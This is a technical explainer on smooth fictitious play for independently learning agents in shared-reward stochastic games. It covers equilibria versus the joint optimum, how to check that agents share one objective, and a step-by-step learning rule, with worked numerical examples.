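# Smooth fictitious play in shared-reward stochastic games: when independently learning AI agents reach a joint optimum

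## The problem: one shared objective, several separate learners

Smooth fictitious play is a learning rule for agents who interact repeatedly. Each agent counts what the others have done so far, works out how well each of its own actions would do if the others kept to those proportions, and picks an action at random, with better actions more likely. Economists first studied the rule in repeated play of one fixed game. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, extended it to environments that change with the agents' actions. They proved that if all the agents have the same expected rewards and follow the rule, their behaviour settles into an equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour, when the reward includes a bonus for randomness. No coordinator directs the agents, and none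 of them needs to know the others' payoffs.

An equilibrium can still be worse than the best the team could do, because the agents choose separately. A central planner who controlled the whole team would face an ordinary optimisation problem, which is to choose the best joint action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that reducing the game to this problem is correct for the planner but not for independent learners. The reduction preserves the value of the best joint action but loses which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. Two friends who want to meet, and who know two equally good cafés, may go to different ones even though they agree about everything.

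### Stochastic games, equilibria and the joint optimum

The stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, models a changing environment. It has finitely many states and players, and each player has finitely many actions. At every step the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action determines the current rewards and the probability of each next state. A player may therefore benefit from giving up some reward now to steer the game towards a better state.

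Players weigh present against future with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the normalised form that Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum*, use, a player's discounted payoff is the expected value of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_k,a_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $a_k$ the joint action and $r$ the player's reward. The factor $1-\gamma$ only sets the scale: a player who earns 1 at every step has a discounted payoff of 1.

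A strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but a stationary strategy depends only on the current state. It consists of one probability distribution over actions for each state. A stationary Nash equilibrium is a combination of stationary strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has at least one. Baudin and Laraki note that his result also makes equilibria easy to check, because only stationary deviations without randomising need to be tested. With two states and two actions, each player has only four of these.

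In an identical-interest game, every player has the same expected reward for every state and joint action. A joint optimum is a combination of strategies with the highest expected discounted team reward. Every joint optimum is an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by deviating alone, the whole team would gain by the same amount, and the original combination would not have been the best. An equilibrium can still fall short of the joint optimum, because it only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, not gains that require two players to change together.

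### A two-agent example

Two agents each choose A or B. The reward is 1 if both choose A, 0.6 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

The joint optimum is for both agents to choose A. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, since an agent who switches to A alone reduces the reward from 0.6 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently chooses A with probability 0.375. Against such a partner, the expected reward is 0.375 for choosing A and 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375 for choosing B, so neither agent has a reason to change. The team does worse there than under either of the two conventions, both choosing A or both choosing B. A convention is one of several equilibria on which a team may settle.

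The two-state version keeps the actions and adds a better and a worse environment:

| Joint action | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Chance that the next state is state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With γ = 0.9, the joint optimum is for both agents to always choose A, which gives a discounted payoff of 0.91 from state 1 and 0.86 from state 2. If both always choose B, they get 0.546 and 0.516, but this is also an equilibrium. An agent that switches to A for one step gets no immediate reward and then an even chance of either state, worth 0.9 × 0.531, or about 0.478, which is less than always-B gives from either state. Matching on A in state 1 and B in state 2 (worth 0.874 from state 1) is also an equilibrium, as is the reverse (0.582). Even this small game therefore has four equilibria in which neither agent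 randomises, and only one is the joint optimum.

The game is also ergodic, meaning that both states keep recurring whatever the agents do, since each always has at least a 0.2 chance of being next. Agents gather experience about a state only while they are in it, so this recurrence lets them keep learning about both.

### Fictitious play when there is only one state

*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes a classroom game which suggests that sensible agents may not reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone. Students pick numbers between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In practice students average around 30, so the winning number is around 20, and a student who reasons to the equilibrium and picks 0 loses. When a group repeats the game and sees the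 results, its choices move towards the equilibrium. Reasoning helps even less when a game has several equilibria, as the A/B game does.

The oldest model of learning by repetition is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 as a way of computing the value of a zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss). Players choose arbitrarily in the first round. From then on, each treats the frequencies of the others' past actions as if they were fixed strategies, and plays a best response to them. The belief about another player is a running average,

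$$\hat\pi_{k+1}=\hat\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\left(a_k-\hat\pi_k\right),$$

where $\hat\pi_k$ holds the frequencies after $k$ rounds and $a_k$ is the next action that player takes. The belief is mistaken, because the others are learning too. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure works anyway in two-person zero-sum games.

In the one-state A/B game, suppose agent 1 opens with A and agent 2 with B. Each then plays the best response to the other's opening move, so both switch and they mismatch again. By now each has seen the other play A once and B once. Against those frequencies, the expected payoff is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so both choose A in the third round and stay there. If both had opened with B, they would have stayed on B forever.

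The double switch happens only because the agents move simultaneously. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found that Brown had the players update in turn, and that later writers changed this without much comment. Under Brown's version, agent 2 would see the opening A and match it immediately. Berger showed that in a large class of games that includes this one, every switch under alternating play follows a path of improvements, so play cannot cycle and has to end at an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

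For simultaneous play the key result is from Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*: in every identical-interest game, with any number of players, the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, restate it and add that neither the opening moves nor the way players break ties makes a difference to whether the frequencies converge. (The opening moves can certainly affect which equilibrium they reach, as the A/B game shows.)

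The proof, which Castiglione and Arslan (2025), in *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information*, adapt to games with sequential moves, tracks a single number. Write $f_t$ for everyone's action frequencies after $t$ rounds, and $u(f_t)$ for the reward the team would expect if each player drew actions independently with those frequencies. One more round moves player $i$'s frequencies a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards its latest action $b^i$. The common payoff therefore changes by

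$$u(f_{t+1})-u(f_t)=\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_i\left[u(b^i,f_t^{-i})-u(f_t)\right]+O\!\left(\frac{1}{t^2}\right),$$

where $f_t^{-i}$ stands for the frequencies of everyone except $i$. Each bracket is the most that player $i$ could gain by changing alone, and it is never negative, because $b^i$ is a best response. The last term comes from several players moving at once, and over all rounds it adds up to something finite. Since $u$ cannot exceed the largest reward, the gains also have a finite total. But the weights $1/(t+1)$ add up to infinity, so the brackets cannot stay above any fixed level. Nor can they keep springing back, because the frequencies move more and more slowly. They go to zero, and at zero no player can gain alone. In the run that began with a mismatch, $u(f_t)$ goes 0, 0.4, 0.51, 0.6 over the first four rounds and climbs towards 1.

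The argument uses the common payoff when it sums over players, since every bracket measures a gain in the same quantity. With private payoffs, one player's gain could be another's loss, and the total need not rise. In 1964, Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the beliefs never settle. The argument also relies on the payoff being linear in each player's own frequencies. With several states, the discounted payoff is not linear in this way, so the multi-state rule also needs a running estimate of each state's value.

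"Converge" refers to the frequencies of the agents' actions, which can settle at an equilibrium while the team does badly. If the example also gave a reward of 1 when both agents choose B, and the agents started with a mismatch, each would be indifferent after two rounds. If they kept breaking ties the wrong way, they would mismatch forever. The frequencies would converge to half A and half B, an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 0.5, but the team would earn 0 in every round. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* treats convergence of beliefs as an inappropriate criterion for coordination games, and credits the point to Fudenberg and Kreps (1993). The unequal payoffs in the original A/B game prevent an endless mismatch, but anyone auditing a team should look at realised rewards as well as frequencies.

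### The smooth version

Classical fictitious play is predictable, so an adversary can exploit it. In matching pennies, a player calls heads or tails and wins 1 for a correct guess. An opponent who knows the player's deterministic rule can compute each call in advance and show the other side. The player then wins nothing, although always calling whichever side the opponent showed more often would have won at least half the rounds. Fudenberg and Levine (1995) explain in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that the same strategy defeats any deterministic procedure, so a rule that guarantees good average results against every opponent must sometimes randomise.

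Their smooth version adds a reward for randomness. Let $u(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ against the others' past frequencies. The player chooses the probabilities $y(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,u(a)+\tau H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_a y(a)\log y(a).$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature τ is its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to each $y(a)$ to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives $u(a)-\tau(\log y(a)+1)-\lambda=0$, and solving for $y(a)$ gives the logit response:

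$$y(a)=\frac{\exp(u(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(u(b)/\tau)}.$$

In the one-state A/B game, an agent that has seen its partner choose A half the time expects a payoff of 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B. It chooses A with probability 0.88 at τ = 0.1, but only 0.55 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.01, the probability that it chooses B is about two in a billion.

*Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995) showed that a player using this exponential rule earns nearly as much as the best fixed reply to the opponents' historical frequencies, whatever the opponents do. This holds even if an opponent knows the player's probabilities, but not if the opponent knows the action drawn. Fudenberg and Levine stress that the guarantee is fairly weak in one respect, because it concerns overall frequencies and allows a player to miss simple patterns. Against a coin that strictly alternates between heads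 and tails, for example, it requires the player to win only half the time.

Agents with a common reward have nothing to gain from exploiting one another, so the main benefit of randomising is exploration. Every action keeps a positive probability, so the agents keep trying every joint action. Two deterministic agents that had settled on B would never find out the reward for A/A. But exploration may not be enough to lead agents to choose A/A. Even after they learn that A/A gives a reward of 1, each still expects the other to choose B, so B remains the better reply.

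### What each agent sees

In the model-free version of the rule, the version relevant to agents in an unfamiliar environment, Baudin and Laraki assume that each agent observes the current state, all players' past actions, and its own reward after each step. The reward includes noise with zero mean and bounded variance, whose distribution may depend on the history, the state and the others' actions. The agent does not know its expected rewards or the transition probabilities in advance. It estimates the expected rewards by averaging what it received each time a given joint action occurred in a given state, and the transition probabilities by counting which state came next.

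An agent never sees the others' rewards. In the A/B game, it can learn that A/A gives it a reward of about 1, but it cannot tell from its observations that its partner receives the same. Someone outside the game has to establish that the objective is shared.

Seeing the others' actions is a substantial assumption. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three levels of information: players who know the payoffs and transitions and see each other's actions, players who see the actions but have to learn the rest, and players who see only their own actions and rewards. The model-free rule belongs to the middle level. An agent at the lowest level could not compute the frequencies the rule responds to.

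Someone with a particular team of learning agents needs to know whether the convergence theorem covers that team and, if it does, how good an outcome to expect. The first thing to check is whether the agents share an objective, because the theorem for teams doesn't apply without one. Next come the learning rule, with the reasons it converges, and the temperature, which affects how far the resulting equilibrium lies from an exact one. It makes sense to ask whether the team has reached the joint optimum or a poorer convention, and how long it needs to settle, only after these checks. The remaining checks cover departures from the model: hidden actions or states, co-players who change, and finally teams of language-model agents.

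## Checking that the agents share one objective

To check whether a team plays an identical-interest game, as the convergence theorem requires, an auditor needs access to every agent's rewards. If the system computes one number and sends it to every agent, reading the reward code is enough. If each agent receives its own signal, the auditor can log the rewards, average them for each state and joint action, and subtract one agent's averages from another's. In the two-state A/B game this means comparing eight entries, one for each combination of two states and four joint actions. There are four cases to tell apart:

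| Difference between the agents' average rewards | Type of game | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from noise | Identical-interest game | Yes |
| One constant per agent, the same in every entry | Team game | Yes |
| Irregular, but one common function records what any agent gains by changing strategy alone | Markov potential game | Only if it is also a team game |
| Irregular, and a common function fits only roughly | α-potential game | No |

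Noise limits how small a difference the auditor can detect. Suppose each agent's reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. After $n$ visits to an entry, the difference between two agents' averages has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$, or about 0.07 at 100 visits. A true difference of 0.2 would probably show up, but one of 0.05 would not. The noise also has to average to zero. If a faulty sensor adds 0.2 whenever its agent chooses B, that agent has a different expected reward, and the learning rule will respond to the difference.

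Some of the most important entries may have very little data. Whether "both choose A" is an equilibrium depends on what an agent gets by switching to B alone. In the one-state game at τ = 0.1, an agent whose partner always chooses A picks B about once in 22,000 rounds. Logs from a settled team are nearly useless for this entry, so the auditor needs logs from early in training or test runs with prescribed actions.

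Agents with equal rewards can still have different objectives if their discount factors or entropy bonuses differ. For example, two agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 can disagree about whether to give up reward now for a better state later. Baudin and Laraki's model uses a single discount factor for all players, and in identical-interest games they give every player the same entropy bonus, so the players still share one objective once the bonus is included.

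### Rewards that differ by a constant

In a team game, agent $i$'s reward is $r_s(a)+c^i$, where $r_s(a)$ is common to all agents and $c^i$ is a constant. Baudin and Laraki state that all their convergence results extend to these games. The constant adds the same amount to the payoff of every action, so it cancels out of the logit response.

The agents don't need to start with the same expectations either. *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022) proves that the rule without the entropy term converges in team games even when the players begin with different estimates of the continuation payoffs.

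The constant must be the same in every state. Suppose agent 2 receives a bonus $d$ at every step spent in state 2 of the A/B game, regardless of the actions chosen. Within each state the agents' incentives still look identical, but agent 2 now has a reason to stay in state 2. If both always choose A, the chance of staying is 0.2, and a mismatch raises it to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, agent 2 loses 0.05 in normalised discounted payoff from a one-step mismatch in state 2 and gains $0.027(d-0.5)$. Once $d$ exceeds about 2.35, agent 2 does better by deliberately failing to coordinate.

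The definition also excludes games in which agents' rewards differ in scale. An agent that receives twice the team reward ranks all outcomes as its partners do, but its rewards don't differ from theirs by a constant amount. Converting all rewards to the same units before learning fixes this.

### Raising one agent's reward for B

In the one-state A/B game, suppose agent 1 keeps the original rewards, while agent 2 receives an extra $b$ whenever it chooses B. If agent 1 chooses A with probability $p$, agent 2's expected reward is $p$ for A and $0.6(1-p)+b$ for B. Agent 2 therefore prefers A only when $p$ is above $(0.6+b)/1.6$.

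| Extra reward $b$ | Agent 2's reward if both choose B | Agent 2's reward for switching to B alone | How often agent 1 must choose A for agent 2 to prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | More than 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | More than 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | More than 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | More than 87.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Never (indifferent at 100%) |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Never |

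When $b>0.4$, a different convention is better for each agent. Both choosing A remains an equilibrium until $b=1$, because agent 2 gets 1 there and only $b$ if it switches alone. When $b>1$, B is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does, and the only equilibrium left is for both to choose B, where agent 1 gets 0.6 instead of 1.

The team can fail to reach the better convention, A/A, well before that point. With the original rewards, classical fictitious play that opened with agent 1 on A and agent 2 on B reached A/A in the third round. With $b=0.8$, the same opening leads to a second mismatch and then a third, because agent 2 has seen A only half the time and now needs to see it 87.5% of the time before playing it. By the fourth round agent 1 has seen mostly B, so it switches to B, and both agents play B from then on.

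If the extra reward came only when both agents chose B, A/A would remain an equilibrium however large that reward was, because an agent that switched alone would still get nothing. If every choice of B earns the extra reward, a smaller one is enough to break the equilibrium in the two-state game. "Always A" stops being an equilibrium there at about $b=0.64$, because coordinating on A earns only 0.5 in state 2, so agent 2 gives up less by switching in that state.

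Neither agent could tell from its own payoffs that their objectives differ. Agent 1 receives 1, 0.6 or 0 in every row of the table, as it would in a true team. Agent 2's rewards are consistent with a team whose common reward favours B. Their actions contain some evidence of the difference. After seeing its partner choose A half the time, an agent with the original rewards chooses A with probability 0.88 at τ = 0.1, while agent 2 with $b=0.2$ chooses it with probability 0.5. But agent 1 would have to know agent 2's learning rule and temperature to use this evidence, and smooth fictitious play does not infer a partner's rewards from its actions.

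### Markov potential games

The one-state game with the extra reward is no longer a team game, but it is still a potential game, which means that whenever a single player deviates, that player's gain or loss equals the change in one common function. This function is the original team reward plus $b$ whenever agent 2 chooses B. Only the team reward term changes when agent 1 switches actions, while both terms change when agent 2 switches, and in each case the total change equals the switching agent's gain or loss.

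An auditor can test whether a common function exists without guessing its form. Starting from A/A, the auditor changes one agent's action at a time, passing through all four joint actions and back to A/A, and adds up the gains to whichever agent switches. Agent 2 switches to B and gains $b-1$; agent 1 switches to B and gains 0.6; agent 2 switches back to A and gains $-(0.6+b)$; agent 1 switches back to A and gains 1. The total is zero, as it must be if a common function exists.

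Fictitious play also converges in one-state potential games, where agents can have different objectives. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the agents share an objective.

With several states the requirement is much stronger. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one in which a single function Φ matches every such gain or loss in discounted reward. Let $x$ be any combination of stationary strategies, and let $y$ be the same combination after player $i$ alone has changed strategy. Then, for every starting state $s$,

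$$V^i_s(y)-V^i_s(x)=\Phi_s(y)-\Phi_s(x),$$

where $V^i_s$ is player $i$'s expected discounted reward from state $s$. The function has to account for the long-run consequences of a change, including its effect on which states the game visits.

Few games meet this condition. Baudin and Laraki report John Holler's result, from his 2020 doctoral thesis, that players in an exact potential game with several states either cannot influence the transitions or have the same payoff function up to a constant. The bonus for time spent in state 2 suggests why. It would be harmless if the agents couldn't affect how long they stayed there, but they can, so it gives agent 2 a motive that agent 1 lacks.

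For an auditor, this means Markov potential games add little to the team games already covered, mainly the case where actions don't affect the next state. Baudin and Laraki note that this case is easy because each player can run smooth fictitious play separately in every state and ignore the future. If the agents influence the transitions, finding a potential in each state separately isn't enough to show that the game is a Markov potential game. Guo and colleagues also mention a lack of real-world examples that anyone can prove to be Markov potential games.

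### Rewards that only roughly agree

Guo and colleagues relax the definition by allowing the two sides of the equation to differ by at most α. They define a game's α as the smallest worst-case error among all suitable common functions. This extends earlier work on near-potential games, which measured the distance from a one-state game to the nearest potential game. Finding the nearest potential for a one-state game is an ordinary linear programme, but with several states the programme has infinitely many constraints because the function has to fit every possible strategy.

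Every finite stochastic game is an α-potential game for some α, so only the size of α is informative. If each agent's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ, we can bound α by taking the discounted value of the common reward as the potential. A change of strategy can alter the discounted sum of the differences by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so α is no larger than that. Guo and colleagues showed that any strategy combination that maximises the α-potential is an equilibrium to within α. The joint optimum for the common reward is therefore still an approximate equilibrium when the individual rewards differ slightly from the common one.

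That doesn't show that learning agents will get near an equilibrium. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, proved bounds on this for agents who see the state and their own costs, but not one another's actions. The bounds concern Nash regret, the average over time of the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone. They contain a part that shrinks with time and a part that doesn't. How the second part depends on α varies with the setting:

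- If the agents hold their strategies fixed while they gather data, it grows with $\alpha^{1/6}$.
- If they update after every step, it grows with $\alpha^{2/15}$.
- If the potential is itself the discounted value of a one-step function, as in the roughly agreeing team above, α is simply added to the bound.

Because the exponents on α are small in the first two settings, cutting its contribution tenfold requires reducing α by a factor of a million in the first and about 30 million in the second. In the third, reducing α by a factor of ten is enough. However, the third setting requires the agents to have estimates based on the common function, not just on their own rewards, and a persistent error in those estimates adds a further term.

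Another permanent term in the bound depends on how much one agent's action can change the next-state probabilities. In the two-state A/B game, a switch from A/A to a mismatch lowers the probability of state 1 by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, Etesami's expression for this term is about 100, leaving out an unspecified constant, while the largest possible regret on the same scale is 10. The bound is therefore uninformative for this game even when α is zero. The term falls below 10 only if no agent can change the next-state probabilities by more than about 0.07. The bound is therefore better suited to large systems in which each agent has little influence, such as the congestion games Etesami studies, than to small teams.

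These results also concern a different learning rule, natural policy gradient, in which agents repeatedly shift probability towards actions that do better than their current average. Guo and colleagues don't analyse fictitious play for these games either. If team members' rewards differ even slightly, the convergence theorem for smooth fictitious play doesn't apply.

### When each agent receives only its share

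Agents in many teams share an objective but receive local rewards. In traffic control, for example, each signal might measure only the queue at its own junction, while the designers care about the whole network. The raw rewards then differ, often by a lot. One remedy is for the agents to exchange messages and average what they receive.

Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, tested this with agents that see only part of the state. They defined the team reward as the average of the individual rewards. Each agent has two neural networks, a critic that predicts future reward and an actor that chooses actions. After an episode, each agent adds its reward at each step to its critic's prediction of later reward. The agents then average these totals with their neighbours over several rounds of messages and train both networks on the result. Periodically they also average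 the networks' parameters. They would be independent learners if they exchanged no messages, but with enough rounds they would all train on the team average.

In the main version, one randomly chosen pair of agents communicated in each of five rounds. In a team of three, each agent then ends up, on average over the random pairings, with 31/32 of the team average plus 1/32 of its own value. In the Tag task, three predators chase a prey, and only the one that catches it receives ten points. Averaging the rewards this way would give the catcher about 3.5 points and the others about 3.2 each. The agents would still fall into the roughly agreeing case, but with far less disagreement than before.

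Varela and colleagues compared four methods on six tasks: three levels of a foraging game, in which agents sometimes have to work together to collect a fruit, and three movement games. Central training used the team reward and all agents' observations. Each score below is the average return over ten runs at the best point in training, and higher is better.

| Task | Central training | Averaging team values | Averaging critics only | Independent learning |
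|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

Averaging team values performed almost as well as central training on every task. Averaging only the critics' parameters performed worse than no communication in the foraging games. Apparently the agents have to agree on how much the team gained, and sharing the parameters of networks trained on private rewards doesn't make them agree.

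But the benefit depended on the learning algorithm. In a second version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, averaging team values gave worse foraging results than averaging parameters alone. Varela and colleagues suggest that the best approach there may have been for each agent to head for the nearest fruit and ignore the others.

These experiments don't show that smooth fictitious play would converge with averaged rewards, since the agents used other learning rules and didn't observe one another's actions. For a team that does use smooth fictitious play, the safest arrangement is to compute the exact team-average reward and send it to every agent, which makes the game an identical-interest game.

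### The shared reward and the intended goal

A team can pass all these checks and still pursue an objective its designers didn't want, because the theorem concerns the reward the agents receive. If the designers of the A/B game preferred B/B but swapped the two rewards by mistake, the agents would still share one objective, but its joint optimum would be the designers' second choice.

The Spread task has a milder version of this problem. Three agents are supposed to cover three landmarks, but as Varela and colleagues describe the reward, each agent loses points for its distance from the closest landmark and for collisions. Two agents can wait near the same landmark, just far enough apart not to collide, and lose very little while another landmark stays empty. Comparing the agents' rewards would not reveal this, even if they were perfectly averaged. The auditor has to compare the reward with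 the outcome the designers wanted, in this case by counting how many landmarks the agents cover.

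## Running the learning rule step by step

If the agents share an objective, the next check is whether they follow the learning rule that the theorem covers. In a one-state game, each agent gives a logit response to its partner's past action frequencies. With several states, an agent's discounted payoff is not concave in its own stationary strategy. This is a problem for the obvious extension of the rule, which treats a whole stationary strategy as a single action, so that each agent tracks its partner's strategies and responds with a complete strategy of its own.

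Concavity would mean that a half-and-half mixture of two strategies is always worth at least the average of the two. With one state, the mixture is worth exactly the average. In the two-state A/B game with γ = 0.9, suppose the partner always chooses A. Starting from state 1, an agent gets 0.91 if it always chooses A and 0 if it always chooses B. If it chooses A with probability 0.5 in both states, it gets about 0.421, which is less than the average of 0.455. Matching the partner brings a reward now and raises the chance of being in state 1, where matching on A brings twice the reward. An agent that matches half the time collects half the rewards in each state and spends less time in state 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a single-agent example of non-concavity, so the problem doesn't come from having several learners.

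Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007), in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*, showed that fictitious play over whole strategies can fail to converge when several agents learn at once, even in a game with two players, two states, two actions and a single stationary equilibrium. They did not restrict the game to teams. The procedure is also impractical. According to Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, it requires every agent to announce a full stationary strategy at each step, but agents normally see only what their partners do in the current state.

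### The auxiliary game

Baudin and Laraki have the agents run smooth fictitious play separately in each state, on a one-shot game whose payoffs already include the future. Each agent keeps a continuation payoff $u_s$ for every state $s$, which is its running estimate of the discounted reward from that state onward. In state $s$, the joint action $a$ has the auxiliary payoff

$$f_{s,u}(a)=(1-\gamma)\,r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u_{s'},$$

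where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. Shapley used the same construction in 1953. While the continuation payoffs stay fixed, this is an ordinary one-shot game, and its payoff is linear in each agent's probabilities. With only one state, the continuation term is the same for every action and cancels out of the logit response, which leaves the one-state rule with rewards scaled by 1−γ.

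Let $x_s^j$ hold the frequencies of agent $j$'s past actions in state $s$. Every agent keeps these for the whole team, including itself. At each step, agent $i$ does the following:

1. It observes the state $s$ and computes the auxiliary payoff $f_{s,u}(a^i,x_s^{-i})$ of each of its own actions, averaged over the other agents' frequencies in that state.
2. It draws an action, choosing $a^i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(f_{s,u}(a^i,x_s^{-i})/\tau)$.
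3. It sees what everyone did and updates the frequencies for state $s$ only: $x_s^j \leftarrow x_s^j+\frac{1}{N_s}(a^j-x_s^j)$, where $N_s$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far, including this one.
4. It updates the continuation payoff of every state $z$: $u_z \leftarrow u_z+\frac{\beta}{n+1}\left(f_{z,u}(x_z)+\tau H(x_z)-u_z\right)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier steps and $H(x_z)$ is the sum of all the agents' entropies in state $z$.

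Both updates use the frequencies and continuation payoffs from the start of the step. The constant β sets how fast the continuation payoffs change. With β = 1, each payoff is the plain average of all its past targets.

A programmer could go wrong by following the main text of Baudin and Laraki's paper, which moves the frequencies towards the response probabilities, because an agent cannot see its partners' probabilities. The version in their appendix is the one to program, because it uses the actions the agents actually drew, as in step 3. A programmer could also miss part of the entropy bonus. The lecture slides *(Smooth) Fictitious Play for Stochastic Games* (Baudin, Laraki and colleagues, 2023) leave it out of the continuation update, but the published proof requires it both there and in the choice of action.

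The third mistake is to update continuation payoffs only at the visited state, which may look more natural. For the rule without smoothing, Baudin and colleagues state that this variant converges if γ is below one divided by the number of states. This condition doesn't cover the two-state example, where γ would have to be below 0.5. Updating every state requires only more computation, because an agent can work out a state's auxiliary payoff without being in that state.

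### One step in the two-state game

Suppose the two agents have played 100 steps, 50 in each state, and each has chosen A half the time in both states. Their continuation payoffs are 0.5 for state 1 and 0.2 for state 2, and the game is now in state 1. The auxiliary payoffs are:

| Joint action | 0.1 × reward | 0.9 × expected continuation payoff | Auxiliary payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.100 | 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.396 | 0.496 |
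| Both B | 0.060 | 0.396 | 0.456 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.315 | 0.315 |

Each agent expects its partner to choose A half the time, so choosing A is worth (0.496 + 0.315)/2 = 0.4055 and choosing B is worth (0.456 + 0.315)/2 = 0.3855. The logit response gives A a probability of 0.55 at τ = 0.1 and 0.88 at τ = 0.01. The preference for A is weaker than in the one-state game at the same temperature, because the factor 1−γ shrinks the difference in rewards to a tenth.

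Suppose agent 1 draws A and agent 2 draws B. Both agents record a 51st visit to state 1. The frequency of A in that state becomes 26/51 (0.510) for agent 1 and 25/51 (0.490) for agent 2. The frequencies for state 2 do not change.

The next calculation updates the continuation payoffs, with β = 1 and τ = 0.1. If both agents choose A half the time, the average auxiliary payoff in state 1 is 0.3955. Each agent's entropy is log 2, or 0.693, so their combined entropy of 1.386 gives a bonus of 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139 and a target of 0.534. The estimate moves 1/101 of the way to the target, from 0.5 to 0.5003. In state 2, the same calculation gives a target of 0.514, and the estimate moves from 0.2 to 0.2031, even though the agents were not in state 2 on this step.

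The continuation payoffs can climb above 1, the largest reward in the game, even in a correct implementation. They include the bonuses the agents expect to collect later, which add up to more than the bonus for one step.

### When the agents don't know the game

The steps above assume that every agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. In the model-free version, agent $i$ replaces them with averages of what it has seen:

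$$\hat r_s^i(a)=\frac{\text{total reward received after } a \text{ in } s}{N(s,a)},\qquad \hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ counts how often the team played joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ counts how often $s'$ followed. The agent puts these estimates into the auxiliary payoff and otherwise follows the same four steps. After each step it also updates the reward average and transition counts for the state and joint action it has just seen.

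Suppose the agents have both chosen A in state 1 twelve times, with an average reward of 1.04, and the game stayed in state 1 nine of those times. The estimated auxiliary payoff is 0.1 × 1.04 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4865, while the true value is 0.496. If the game had stayed in state 1 ten times, the estimate would be 0.0225 higher. It would take an error of 0.225 in the average reward to shift the estimate as much. When γ is close to 1, a few unlucky transitions can therefore distort an agent's estimate more than noisy rewards do.

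### What the agents store and what they must agree on

In the two-state game, each agent stores two continuation payoffs, two visit counts, the frequency of A for each agent in each state (four numbers), eight reward averages and sixteen transition counts. It doesn't need to store the history, because every update is incremental. Baudin and Laraki make this point about their earlier rule without smoothing. Memory stays constant over time but grows quickly with the number of agents, because the reward and transition tables have an entry for every joint action. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so with two states each agent would need 2,048 reward averages and 4,096 transition counts.

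The agents don't exchange messages while they learn, but before learning starts, their designers have to fix the discount factor, the entropy bonus and its temperature, the constant β, and the starting continuation payoffs.

Step 4 adds up all the agents' entropies so that every agent computes the same bonus. If each agent counted only its own entropy, then at τ = 0.1 an agent that always chose A in some state would compute a bonus of 0 for that state, while a partner that chose evenly would compute 0.069, and their continuation payoffs would diverge. The partner's entropy makes no difference in step 2, because an agent cannot change it by choosing a different action.

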